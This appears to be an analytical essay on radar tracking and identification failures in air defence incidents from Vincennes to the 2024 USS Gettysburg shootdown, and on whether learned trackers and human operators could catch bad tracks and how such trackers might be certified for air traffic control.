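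Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and spent much of it fighting Iranian gunboats. The aircraft had not answered radio warnings. It was inside its 20-mile-wide corridor but three or four miles off the centre, which Rogers found suspicious because the airliners he had seen kept to the middle. The crew's experience of unidentified aircraft was also unrepresentative of the Gulf's air traffic. In the previous month, US ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week.

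Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal, and criticised Captain Rogers's air-warfare adviser for not checking the altitude on the console in front of him. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because so much else was uncertain and so little time was left. Crowe also played down the mistaken F-14 label, arguing that Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified and possibly hostile aircraft the same way. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

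The errors in the air picture persisted after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public statement with the investigation. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its usual corridor, and only the recordings showed how wrong this was.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

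On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery that should have defended the area never engaged the missile because of a tracking error. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, traces the failure to the battery's clock.

When the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile should appear next and examined only a small region there, called the range gate. This is the same idea as the gate in data association. If the radar found an object inside the region, the system confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it.

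The prediction needed the missile's velocity and the time. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds with only 24 binary digits, which lost a little precision. GAO's figures imply an error of about 95 billionths of a second per tick. After 100 hours, that adds up to

$$9.5\times10^{-8}\ \text{s}\times 10\times 3600\times 100\approx 0.34\ \text{s}$$

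The error is tiny as a share of the running time, but a Scud flies more than a kilometre and a half every second.

| Hours since last restart | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.027 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.069 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.165 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.343 s | 687 m |

The system could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100, so its gate was about five times too far off. (GAO's distances assume a target at about 2,000 m/s. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 m, which is still far outside the limit.)

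The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February, the Patriot project office received data from recorders that Israeli crews had attached to their Patriots, showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50% after 20 hours. Army officials did not work this out before the attack. They assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long, because the Patriot's designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours and to shoot at aircraft and cruise missiles.

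They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

American commanders could have used recorders too, but they feared the devices might shut the system down. The crew therefore had no easy way to discover the problem. A misplaced gate triggers no alarm because the computer discards whatever lies outside it, and the screen looks the same as when no missile is coming.

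### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army had improved the Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles, and the worst failures were now shots at friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired a missile at the radar.

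A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry examined the Tornado case. The Patriot had tracked a real aircraft, but its computer compared the flight path with fixed criteria and classified the track as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The board found the criteria too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq.

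IFF should have corrected the label, but the battery received no reply from the Tornado. The board thought the aircraft's IFF equipment had most likely failed. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the IFF modes that coalition aircraft used, so it could not use that mode to recognise friendly aircraft.

The crew also lacked the wider air picture because much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They believed that a missile was coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to respond. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

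US Central Command's investigation found that Patriot crews had mistaken the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Both accidents therefore began when the system misidentified an aircraft as a missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised IFF's poor performance, the weak links between air defence units and a way of operating that relied too heavily on automation. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while some 60 Patriot units were in the field. If every unit had seen every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes. Real coverage was less complete, but a system that is right nearly every time can evidently still shoot down friendly aircraft in a large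 war.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were preparing to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Gettysburg's crew had mistaken both jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had attacked the carrier's strike group that night.

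The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives the official causes as too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake.

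IFF and Link 16, a data network on which aircraft report their own position and identity, should both have kept the jets labelled as friendly. The investigation, as quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, reported that IFF data went stale or failed to match the tracks that the ship shared with others, and that Link 16 had dropped out repeatedly in the days before. Link 16 was also down for about three hours that evening, according to Marine Corps Times.

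The radar picture also had gaps. TWZ reports that Gettysburg had to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing on the ship, and that the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar. Crew members believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared on the screens as "unknown".

The watch changed while the jets were on their way back, and according to The Washington Times (2025) the new operators did not know that IFF was faulty. That ignorance matters a great deal when an aircraft does not reply. Suppose that the other evidence gives a 95% chance that a contact is friendly, and that missiles never reply. If m is the chance that the ship misses a friendly aircraft's reply, then

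$$P(\text{friend}\mid\text{no reply})=\frac{0.95\,m}{0.95\,m+0.05}$$

If a working system misses 2% of replies, getting no reply cuts the chance that the contact is friendly to 28%. If a faulty system misses half of them, the chance is still 90%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a missing reply would justify alarm if the system were working and very little if it were faulty.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, before the Navy published its findings. Eyer believes that at least one operator got a friendly IFF reply from the first jet. In his account, the ship then lost the jet when it cut radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the radar found the jet again, someone labelled the new track as a missile. The account is unofficial, but the official findings confirm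 the reduced coverage. The problem he describes is also a familiar one, because a label does not automatically carry over when a tracker loses a target and starts a new track.

Even so, the investigators put most of the blame on people. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that crews across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. According to Marine Corps Times, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, yet the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire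 for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had already found "significant degradation" in the system that lets Gettysburg share tracks and identities with other units. Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group, so the crews had had little time to learn to work around such equipment faults together. The Navy later found the IFF software problem on other ships, and a senior officer told TWZ that it had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

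### A misaligned radar, and two losses in 2026

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had failed to realign the radar with north after the unit moved. The bearings were off by more than 100 degrees, so the airliner seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west when it was climbing away from the airport. The operator could not reach the command centre and fired two missiles without permission. A team from Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, reviewed the evidence and found no sign of a premeditated attack, but criticised Iran for leaving important questions unanswered.

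If a radar's bearings are off by an angle θ, it places an aircraft at range R in the wrong position by

$$d=2R\sin(\theta/2)$$

At a range of 10 km, an error of 100 degrees places the aircraft about 15 km from its true position. But its range, speed and altitude all stay correct, and as with the slightly misaligned radar described earlier, a check on the innovations would not reveal the error. The crew could have found it by comparing the picture with a second radar or with the known position of the airport.

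Much less is known about two losses in 2026. In March, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) describes this as friendly fire, but that description doesn't show what the Kuwaiti crews had on their screens.

On 4 December the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that two days later US Central Command gave a preliminary assessment of "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". The incident came after Iran's Revolutionary Guards had launched drones and missiles towards American forces and commercial ships. The pilot was rescued in good condition, and a full investigation is under way. "Incorrect targeting" could mean a bad track, a wrong label or a bad decision, so this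 case is not yet evidence for or against any kind of tracker.

### Would a better tracker have helped?

| Case | Tracking | Identification | Communication | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Accurate | Another aircraft's IFF reply linked to the airliner | Climb reported as a descent; no word from Sides | Fired without checking the altitude |
| Dhahran | Range gate in the wrong place | None | Vague warning; late software | No regular restarts |
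| Tornado, 2003 | No known fault | Aircraft classed as a missile; no IFF reply | No access to the wider air picture | Fired within about a minute |
| Gettysburg | Gaps in radar coverage | Jets taken for missiles | Operators unaware of the IFF fault | Fired despite contrary evidence; slow to cease fire |
| PS752 | Bearings off by more than 100 degrees | Airliner taken for a threat | No contact with the command centre | Fired without permission |

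Dhahran is the only case in which better tracking software would clearly have removed the main fault. The software needed a correct clock, since a more sophisticated motion model would have used the same wrong time.

On Vincennes, the tracker was right, but the crew lacked a clear display of its output. Crowe recommended looking at a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. In the Tornado case, the remedies were narrower criteria for missiles, working IFF and more time. A perfect tracker would still have put PS752's track in the wrong place, however smooth and precise that track was.

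Gettysburg is harder to judge. A better tracker might have kept following the jets through a short gap in coverage and so preserved their labels. But at 250 knots a jet covers about 23 km in three minutes. After a gap that long, any aircraft that appears within 23 km of the last known position could be the same one, and no motion model can reliably restore its identity. The ship would need a new IFF reply or Link 16 message, but those systems had failed. Accurate speeds could have helped, since a jet slowing to land is much slower than a typical anti-ship missile, but none of the accounts gives the speeds the crew saw.

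More accurate tracking can make a wrong decision more damaging. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship fired at an American MQ-9 drone by mistake, and that the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned. The ship would probably have shot down the drone if its radar had worked.

These cases probably understate how often tracking fails. Governments investigate when a missile hits an airliner or a friendly jet, but there is rarely a public report when a tracker loses an enemy drone for a minute or produces a false track that nobody shoots at. The accidents show how errors in the air picture lead to wrong shots, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of tracks are bad.

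### What could a learned tracker make worse?

A trained model that replaced only the motion model or the filter gain would have changed little on Vincennes or in the Tornado case. The risk is larger when a trained model also labels the target.

Rogers had, in effect, learned from a small sample that airliners fly down the middle of their corridors. A network trained on the same traffic could learn the same rule, and would then classify the same delayed, slightly off-centre airliner as suspicious. If its developers trained it on aircraft that US ships had challenged, the training data would include 125 Iranian military aircraft and two airliners. More data from ordinary flights would help, and a network can be trained on many more flights than a captain on a first tour in the Gulf has seen.

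A machine-learned classifier would not remove the problem the Defense Science Board described, that friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose that 200 friendly aircraft return and two enemy missiles arrive. A classifier that recognises 95% of missiles and mislabels 1% of aircraft as missiles would, on average, label 1.9 missiles and two friendly aircraft as missiles. More than half of its missile warnings would be wrong, even though it would classify about 99% of all the objects correctly.

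Missing data can also mislead a fusion network. If it trains mainly on recordings in which IFF and Link 16 work, it can learn to treat missing signals as evidence of an enemy. In a failure like the one on Gettysburg, it would make the same mistake as the new operators, and make it on every ship running the same software. Developers can train the network on simulated failures and give it the health of each sensor as an input. But that input is useful only if someone reports the fault, and the people on watch on Gettysburg did not know about theirs.

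A learned tracker would also make a failure like Dhahran's harder to explain. GAO's investigators could examine the Patriot's instructions, find the conversion that lost precision and calculate the error for any running time. The Army corrected that fault within days and changed the Patriot's software six times during the war. If a network had lost the Scud, there might have been no single faulty line of code to find. Engineers would have had to replay the radar data to reproduce the failure, then retrain and retest the network while the war continued. They would have had no data from Dhahran to replay, because the Patriot had no built-in recorder and American commanders had decided against attaching one.

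## Can operators catch a bad track in time?

In several of these accidents, someone had the authority to stop the shot and some information that gave them reason to. Armed forces count on such people to catch the errors that testing and monitors miss. The evidence on how well they do this comes from conventional systems and from experiments with simulated advice. There seems to be no public study of crews supervising a learned tracker.

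### Approval, veto and advance limits

An operator can control an automated air defence system by approving each shot, or by vetoing shots it would otherwise fire. Or a commander can set limits in advance on where, when and at what kinds of target the system may fire, and leave the individual shots to the software.

In semi-automatic mode, the American Patriot system needs the operator's approval for each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator vetoes the engagement. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air defence.

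The difference matters most when operators run out of time to check a target. If they check 60% of targets in time and every completed check is correct, a system with a veto would fire at 40 of 100 friendly aircraft labelled hostile, and at all of 100 real missiles. A system that needs approval would fire at none of the friendly aircraft, but it would also fail to fire at 40 of the missiles.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems from public sources and argue that, at machine speed, approval can in practice become a veto. The operator still has to press a button to approve, but has only seconds to find a reason not to. Bode and Watts also argue that successive software updates have moved operators from active control to passive supervision, and that armed forces have come to accept this smaller role as normal without openly debating it.

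Their catalogue supports the first half of that argument better than the second. It records how fast each system can respond in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once. But Bode and Watts acknowledge that the rules for using these systems are opaque and change often, so the catalogue can't show how often crews let a system fire without a real check.

### What is there to check?

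Operators usually see aircraft only through the air picture. If a track is wrong, much of what the screen shows about it is wrong in the same way. Comparing a track's speed with its plotted path is not an independent check, because both come from the tracker.

A sudden jump, a new track number or a long gap between plots suggests that a label may have moved to the wrong aircraft. A smooth track in the wrong place, like PS752's, shows none of these signs.

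An operator who has to approve a shot can look back over the track's history, repeat the IFF query, call another unit or wait for one more plot. An operator with a veto has the same options, but first has to notice that something is wrong, possibly while watching many other tracks. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could catch a problem before harm occurs. Her doubt is reasonable, because looking once at each of 200 tracks, for five seconds each, takes almost 17 minutes.

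Setting limits in advance allows the most thorough checks, because nothing is approaching yet. A commander can confirm that the radar is aligned, that IFF works and which friendly aircraft are still out. But the software applies those limits to tracks, so a rule against firing into a civil air corridor protects an airliner only if the airliner's track lies inside the corridor. A misaligned radar could easily put the track outside.

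### A time budget for one missile

Suppose a missile skims the sea at a height of 5 m towards a ship whose radar antenna is 20 m above the water. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until its distance in kilometres is about

$$4.12\,(\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{5})\approx 27.6$$

At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship 92 seconds later. At 700 m/s, about twice the speed of sound, it takes 39 seconds.

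The operator gets only part of that time. Assume that the ship has to hit the missile at least 5 km away, and that its interceptor needs 8 seconds to fly that far. Bode and Watts report a response time of around six seconds for several close-in defence systems, measured from detection to engagement in automatic mode. Allow 10 seconds more for an IFF query and a comparison with the known positions of friendly aircraft. For a missile first detected at R kilometres and flying at v kilometres per second, the time left for human judgement is

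$$t=\frac{R-5}{v}-8-6-10$$

The table also covers a missile that waves and clutter hide until it is 15 km away, roughly the range Bode and Watts give for close-in systems.

| Missile speed | First detected at | Time to impact | Time left for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 27.6 km | 92 s | 51 s |
| 700 m/s | 27.6 km | 39 s | 8 s |
| 300 m/s | 15 km | 50 s | 9 s |
| 700 m/s | 15 km | 21 s | None (10 s too late) |

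The speeds, intercept distance and identification time are round numbers, and a real ship's figures would differ, but the budget still shows how quickly the margin disappears. An operator with 51 seconds can call another ship. In eight seconds, a radar with a four-second scan delivers only two more plots, and the monitor described earlier needs five plots, or 20 seconds, to raise an alarm. A radar that steers its beam electronically can update the track more often, which speeds up the monitor but not the operator. Reserving time for a second interceptor, in case the first misses, would reduce every figure in the last column.

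Targets at higher altitude come into view earlier. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. But at the speed GAO gives, a Scud covers 100 km in a minute, so a battery would have to detect it from well over 100 km away to give its crew the same time.

### Boredom and panic

An operator can use even a minute only if they are paying attention when it starts. After the Patriot shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence school, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to the Army Research Laboratory's study of the incidents, in which Hawley took part.

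Hawley says that people are very poor at this kind of supervision. An operator who has only been monitoring is slower to notice a fault, and then needs more time to work out what is happening before stepping in. Hawley concludes that an automatic system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic.

Hawley also blames the way the Army introduced the automatic mode. The mode's engagement rules came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the traffic is mixed and misidentification is much more likely. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army trusted the automatic mode more and gave Patriot crews less training and experience. Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. His account is one expert's judgement and not a controlled comparison, but he made the main prediction 11 years before the shootdowns.

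Operators become more likely to miss a bad track as the tracker becomes more reliable. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can persist even when other information contradicts the system. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A learned tracker that rarely fails would give its operators little practice in catching its failures.

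### Experiments with aircraft identification

People under time pressure might rely on automation to cope with the extra work. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues designed an experiment on simulated missile-strike planning to test that idea (*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*). One of the colleagues, M. L. Cummings, also wrote an early paper on automation bias in time-critical decisions.

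*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden.

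In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers described its source as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. The rate was about four percentage points higher in the harder rounds, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Time pressure may have made participants rely more on the advice, but the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, which could explain the increase instead.

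With other factors held constant, people with a moderate background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

Much of this switching may have been sensible. Participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested.

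*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a follow-up that distinguished good advice from bad. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the same test, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look would reveal the answer, cadets switched to incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the figures were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

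Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than over-trust. That figure is doubtful because it apparently counts every unchanged answer as a rejection, even if the answer was already right. The cadets' 516 trials match the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been right in about 258 of them. If all 229 reported rejections of correct advice were refusals to fix a mistake, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in almost nine in ten of those trials, yet they got 77% right in practice.

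The lower rate of over-trust among cadets is more convincing, though its cause is unclear. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The study did not randomly assign people to military training, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training caused the difference.

Both experiments also made checking easier than it is in an air defence unit. Participants had a picture of the aircraft and a prompt to reconsider, but an operator often has neither. The experiments could not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning. Operators face this situation when a track is lost, because they have no recommendation to reject.

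### When the operator is the one who is wrong

On 22 June 2017, the US Missile Defense Agency tested an SM-3 Block IIA interceptor against a ballistic missile target. CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017) reports that a sailor in charge of a data link mistakenly marked the incoming target as friendly, which caused the interceptor to destroy itself. The review was still under way at the time, but the agency's director had already ruled out the interceptor and the Aegis combat system as the root cause.

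A human check can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a system labels 1,000 objects and gets 10 wrong. An operator who corrects eight of those ten but also overturns 3% of the 990 correct labels adds about 30 new errors, so the total rises from 10 to about 32. To reduce the total, this operator would have to overturn fewer than about one in 120 correct labels. This example counts all errors equally, but a commander might accept several missed drones to avoid shooting down one airliner.

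Some attacks also leave no time for human approval. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that a human in the loop sometimes makes a system work less well, and gives ship self-defence as an example. Hawley, who criticises Patriot, agrees that large salvos of ballistic missiles require a high level of automation, and warns that operators who trust the system too little can be overwhelmed. Bode and Watts cite reports that the Russian S-400 can engage up to 36 targets at once and respond in 9 to 10 seconds. If one operator took 10 seconds to approve each target, 36 approvals would take six minutes.

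Automation could also give operators more time to think. If software maintains the tracks and works out the interception, the operator in the first row of the time budget can spend all 51 seconds deciding whether the target is hostile. In Hawley's experience, the gain is often smaller than designers expect, because a more complex system has more status indicators to watch and takes more training to understand.

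### Better training

The West Point results are encouraging for training, but Patriot's record is less so. Since 2003, crews have practised incidents like the shootdowns and learned to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer than before, and that the Army moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

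Experience alone does not reliably protect against automation bias either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

Operators' experience may be less useful with learned trackers. Hawley wants crews to learn when they can trust a system. With a conventional filter, they can learn that tracks lag in hard turns. But Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told the Washington hearing that small changes in the inputs to statistical AI systems can produce very different outputs. Such failures are hard to anticipate from experience, and each retraining may change them.

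### Other views of the target

A display of raw sensor data lets an operator check a track without relying on the tracker's own output. For example, if the screen shows the plots that the tracker rejected, an operator may notice a target flying out of its gate. Reading raw plots takes skill and time, so this method is better suited to checking one suspicious track than to checking 200.

A camera can add information that radar lacks. Bode and Watts quote Thales, which makes the French Crotale system, as saying that radar shows only that something is there, whereas the system's infrared camera can distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, or a Finnish aircraft from a Russian one. This is the manufacturer's description of its own product, not a test result.

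In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information about each case, or both. The AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but the contextual information did. For an air defence crew, the equivalent information might be a flight schedule or a report from another ship that the tracker had not used.

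### Showing the tracker's confidence

The radiologists gained little from the AI partly because they gave its predictions too little weight, and partly because they treated those predictions as independent of their own information. An operator could easily make the second mistake. Suppose the system gives a 90% chance that a track is hostile, and the operator, looking at the same track, puts it at 80%. If hostile and friendly aircraft are equally common, combining these as independent evidence multiplies odds of 9 to 1 by 4 to 1, which gives 36 to 1, or 97%. But the operator has added no new evidence, so the increase from 90% to 97% is unjustified.

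People do not always respond to confidence labels. In the aircraft experiments, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was labelled well tested (8.5% of trials, compared with 4.6%), but the label made almost no difference to the young civilians. The "well-tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, so the label carried no information about accuracy, although Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response to it as a sign of good judgement. The label also described the adviser in general, whereas a tracker would have to score each track separately.

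Such scores are useful only if they tend to be low for bad tracks. Suppose four of 200 tracks are bad and an operator has time to check ten. If the operator picks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one bad track is only about one in five. If three of the bad tracks are among the ten with the lowest confidence, the operator can find all three by checking those ten. But if the tracker assigns high confidence to its bad tracks, as KalmanNet and related methods sometimes did, an operator who checks the ten lowest-scoring tracks will miss them.

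### A forced second look

A unit can require a second person to agree before it fires. If each person misses 30% of bad tracks and their errors are independent, only 9% get past both. As with two sensors, a shared source of error reduces the benefit. If their common display completely hides the error in 20% of bad tracks, and each person independently misses one in eight of the rest, each still misses 30% overall. But 21% then get past both.

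After the Tornado was shot down in 2003, Patriot commanders added a human step before firing. Hawley writes that they kept the launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them to fire, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18.

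In Hawley's account, the crew fired at a track that did not correspond to any aircraft, whereas Central Command's investigation found that they had mistaken the jet for a missile. The second look failed because preparing to fire and permitting the shot were a single action. A separate command to fire would have left the officer time to question the track.

After that shootdown, the Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly to get authorisation first, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of action. No more ballistic missiles came within its range during the invasion, so nobody found out what harm the extra check would have done.

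## What must be shown before a learned tracker can serve air traffic control?

Air traffic controllers also have to trust tracks they can't check by eye, but civil aviation requires evidence about the tracker before anyone relies on it. A control centre has to show that the tracks are accurate enough on real traffic, and the developer has to show how it built the software. A learned tracker could meet the first requirement the same way any other tracker does, but the second was designed for code that people write.

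### Limits on the output

Regulators traditionally approved a new surveillance system by comparing it with a proven one. Thompson (2006) explains that many new technologies could not be approved this way, so international standards were moving towards performance requirements that apply to any technology.

Europe's main example is the EUROCONTROL specification for surveillance performance, which EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2020/014/R* (2020) advised control centres to meet in surveillance for three-mile and five-mile separation. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Surveillance data performance requirements*, each provider must instead define its own requirements and verify that the system's output meets them.

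The table gives some of the specification's limits. Most come from the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Technical Specifications for PJ.14-W2-84f TRL6 Surveillance Performance Monitoring* (2022), which EUROCONTROL and Thales wrote for software that checks compliance. SESAR is the European Union's air traffic research programme.

| Measure | Three-mile separation | Five-mile separation |
|---|---|---|
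| Longest update interval | 5 s | 8 s |
| Intervals with a correct position, all traffic | At least 99% | At least 99% |
| Intervals with a correct position, any one flight | At least 97% | At least 97% |
| Intervals that fall in gaps of more than three intervals | At most 0.5% | At most 0.5% |
| RMSE of position | 300 m | 500 m |
| Error that counts towards a run of errors in one direction | Over 555 m | Over 926 m |
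| Error that makes a report false | Over 1,690 m | Over 2,100 m |
| Age that makes a position false | Over 7 s | Over 10 s |

Three or more successive false reports can form a false track, and the software counts those that appear near a real aircraft. EUROCONTROL's proposed edition 2.0 may change some of these figures.

The software compares each position with the aircraft's true position at the moment the controller sees it, so delay counts as error. At 120 m/s, a two-second delay adds 240 m of error unless the tracker predicts ahead. But a tracker can't use prediction to cover a long gap, because the software counts a position more than seven seconds old as false.

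A tracker that lags in turns can still meet the RMSE limit. If 1% of positions lag by 1,500 m in turns and the rest have errors of 100 m, the RMSE is 180 m, well within the limit. The specification therefore has a separate measure for three or more large errors in the same direction, which would detect this lag. The RMSE excludes errors above 1,690 m, which count as false reports and missed updates instead.

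Scoring is more lenient for short flights. A flight with fewer than 100 intervals loses one percentage point for each interval without a correct position, so a 40-interval flight with three misses scores 97%, although only 92.5% of its intervals have one. Three misses in a row last 15 seconds, long enough for a fast jet to turn around.

Gertz (2002) tested conventional commercial trackers and scored tracking in straight flight and in turns separately, along with false alarms, recovery from wrongly matched plots and the handling of sensor biases. Every manufacturer had to prepare its tracker before it could handle the evaluation's data, because good fusion depends on adapting to the particular sensors. A learned tracker might have to be retrained for each site for the same reason.

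### Fifty hours of ordinary traffic

Alford explains that ordinary traffic ranks first as evidence of compliance, ahead of flight trials, design files, test transponders and artificial targets. The minimum sample is 36,000 five-second measurement intervals, or 50 hours of flight. With a sample of that size, a system below the required standard has a 10% chance of appearing to meet it.

This evidence is useful for assessing common errors because it comes from real aircraft, sensors and weather, but it provides little information about rare manoeuvres. Alford also notes that compliance does not prove the operation is safe. A separate local safety assessment must cover failed transponders and lost GPS.

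Another weakness, which matters more for learned trackers, is that the checking software compares tracks with estimated reference paths, because nobody knows exactly where ordinary traffic was. In the SESAR document's example, the reference comes from the centre's own radars and ADS-B. A tracker trained on paths reconstructed in the same way can learn the reconstruction's errors and score better for repeating them. An independent position recording from some of the aircraft would expose the repeated errors.

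### Code that traces back to a requirement

The usual software standard for ground systems is ED-109A, which the American standards body RTCA publishes as DO-278A. It has six assurance levels, and the required level depends on how much harm a fault could cause. At the stricter levels, developers break each system requirement into detailed software requirements, link these to the code and test the code against them.

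If a tracker has a rule that deletes a track after three missed plots, a reviewer can find the line of code that counts the misses, and a tester can check that the track survives two misses and is deleted after the third. Testers also measure which parts of the code their tests have run. Code that no test reaches may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

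A trained network breaks this chain. The smaller version of KalmanNet has about 25,000 parameters, and none of their individual values can be traced to a requirement. The code that multiplies and adds them is short and easy to trace, but processing a single plot may run almost all of it. Testers could then report nearly complete code coverage without having tested the tracker on a turning aircraft.

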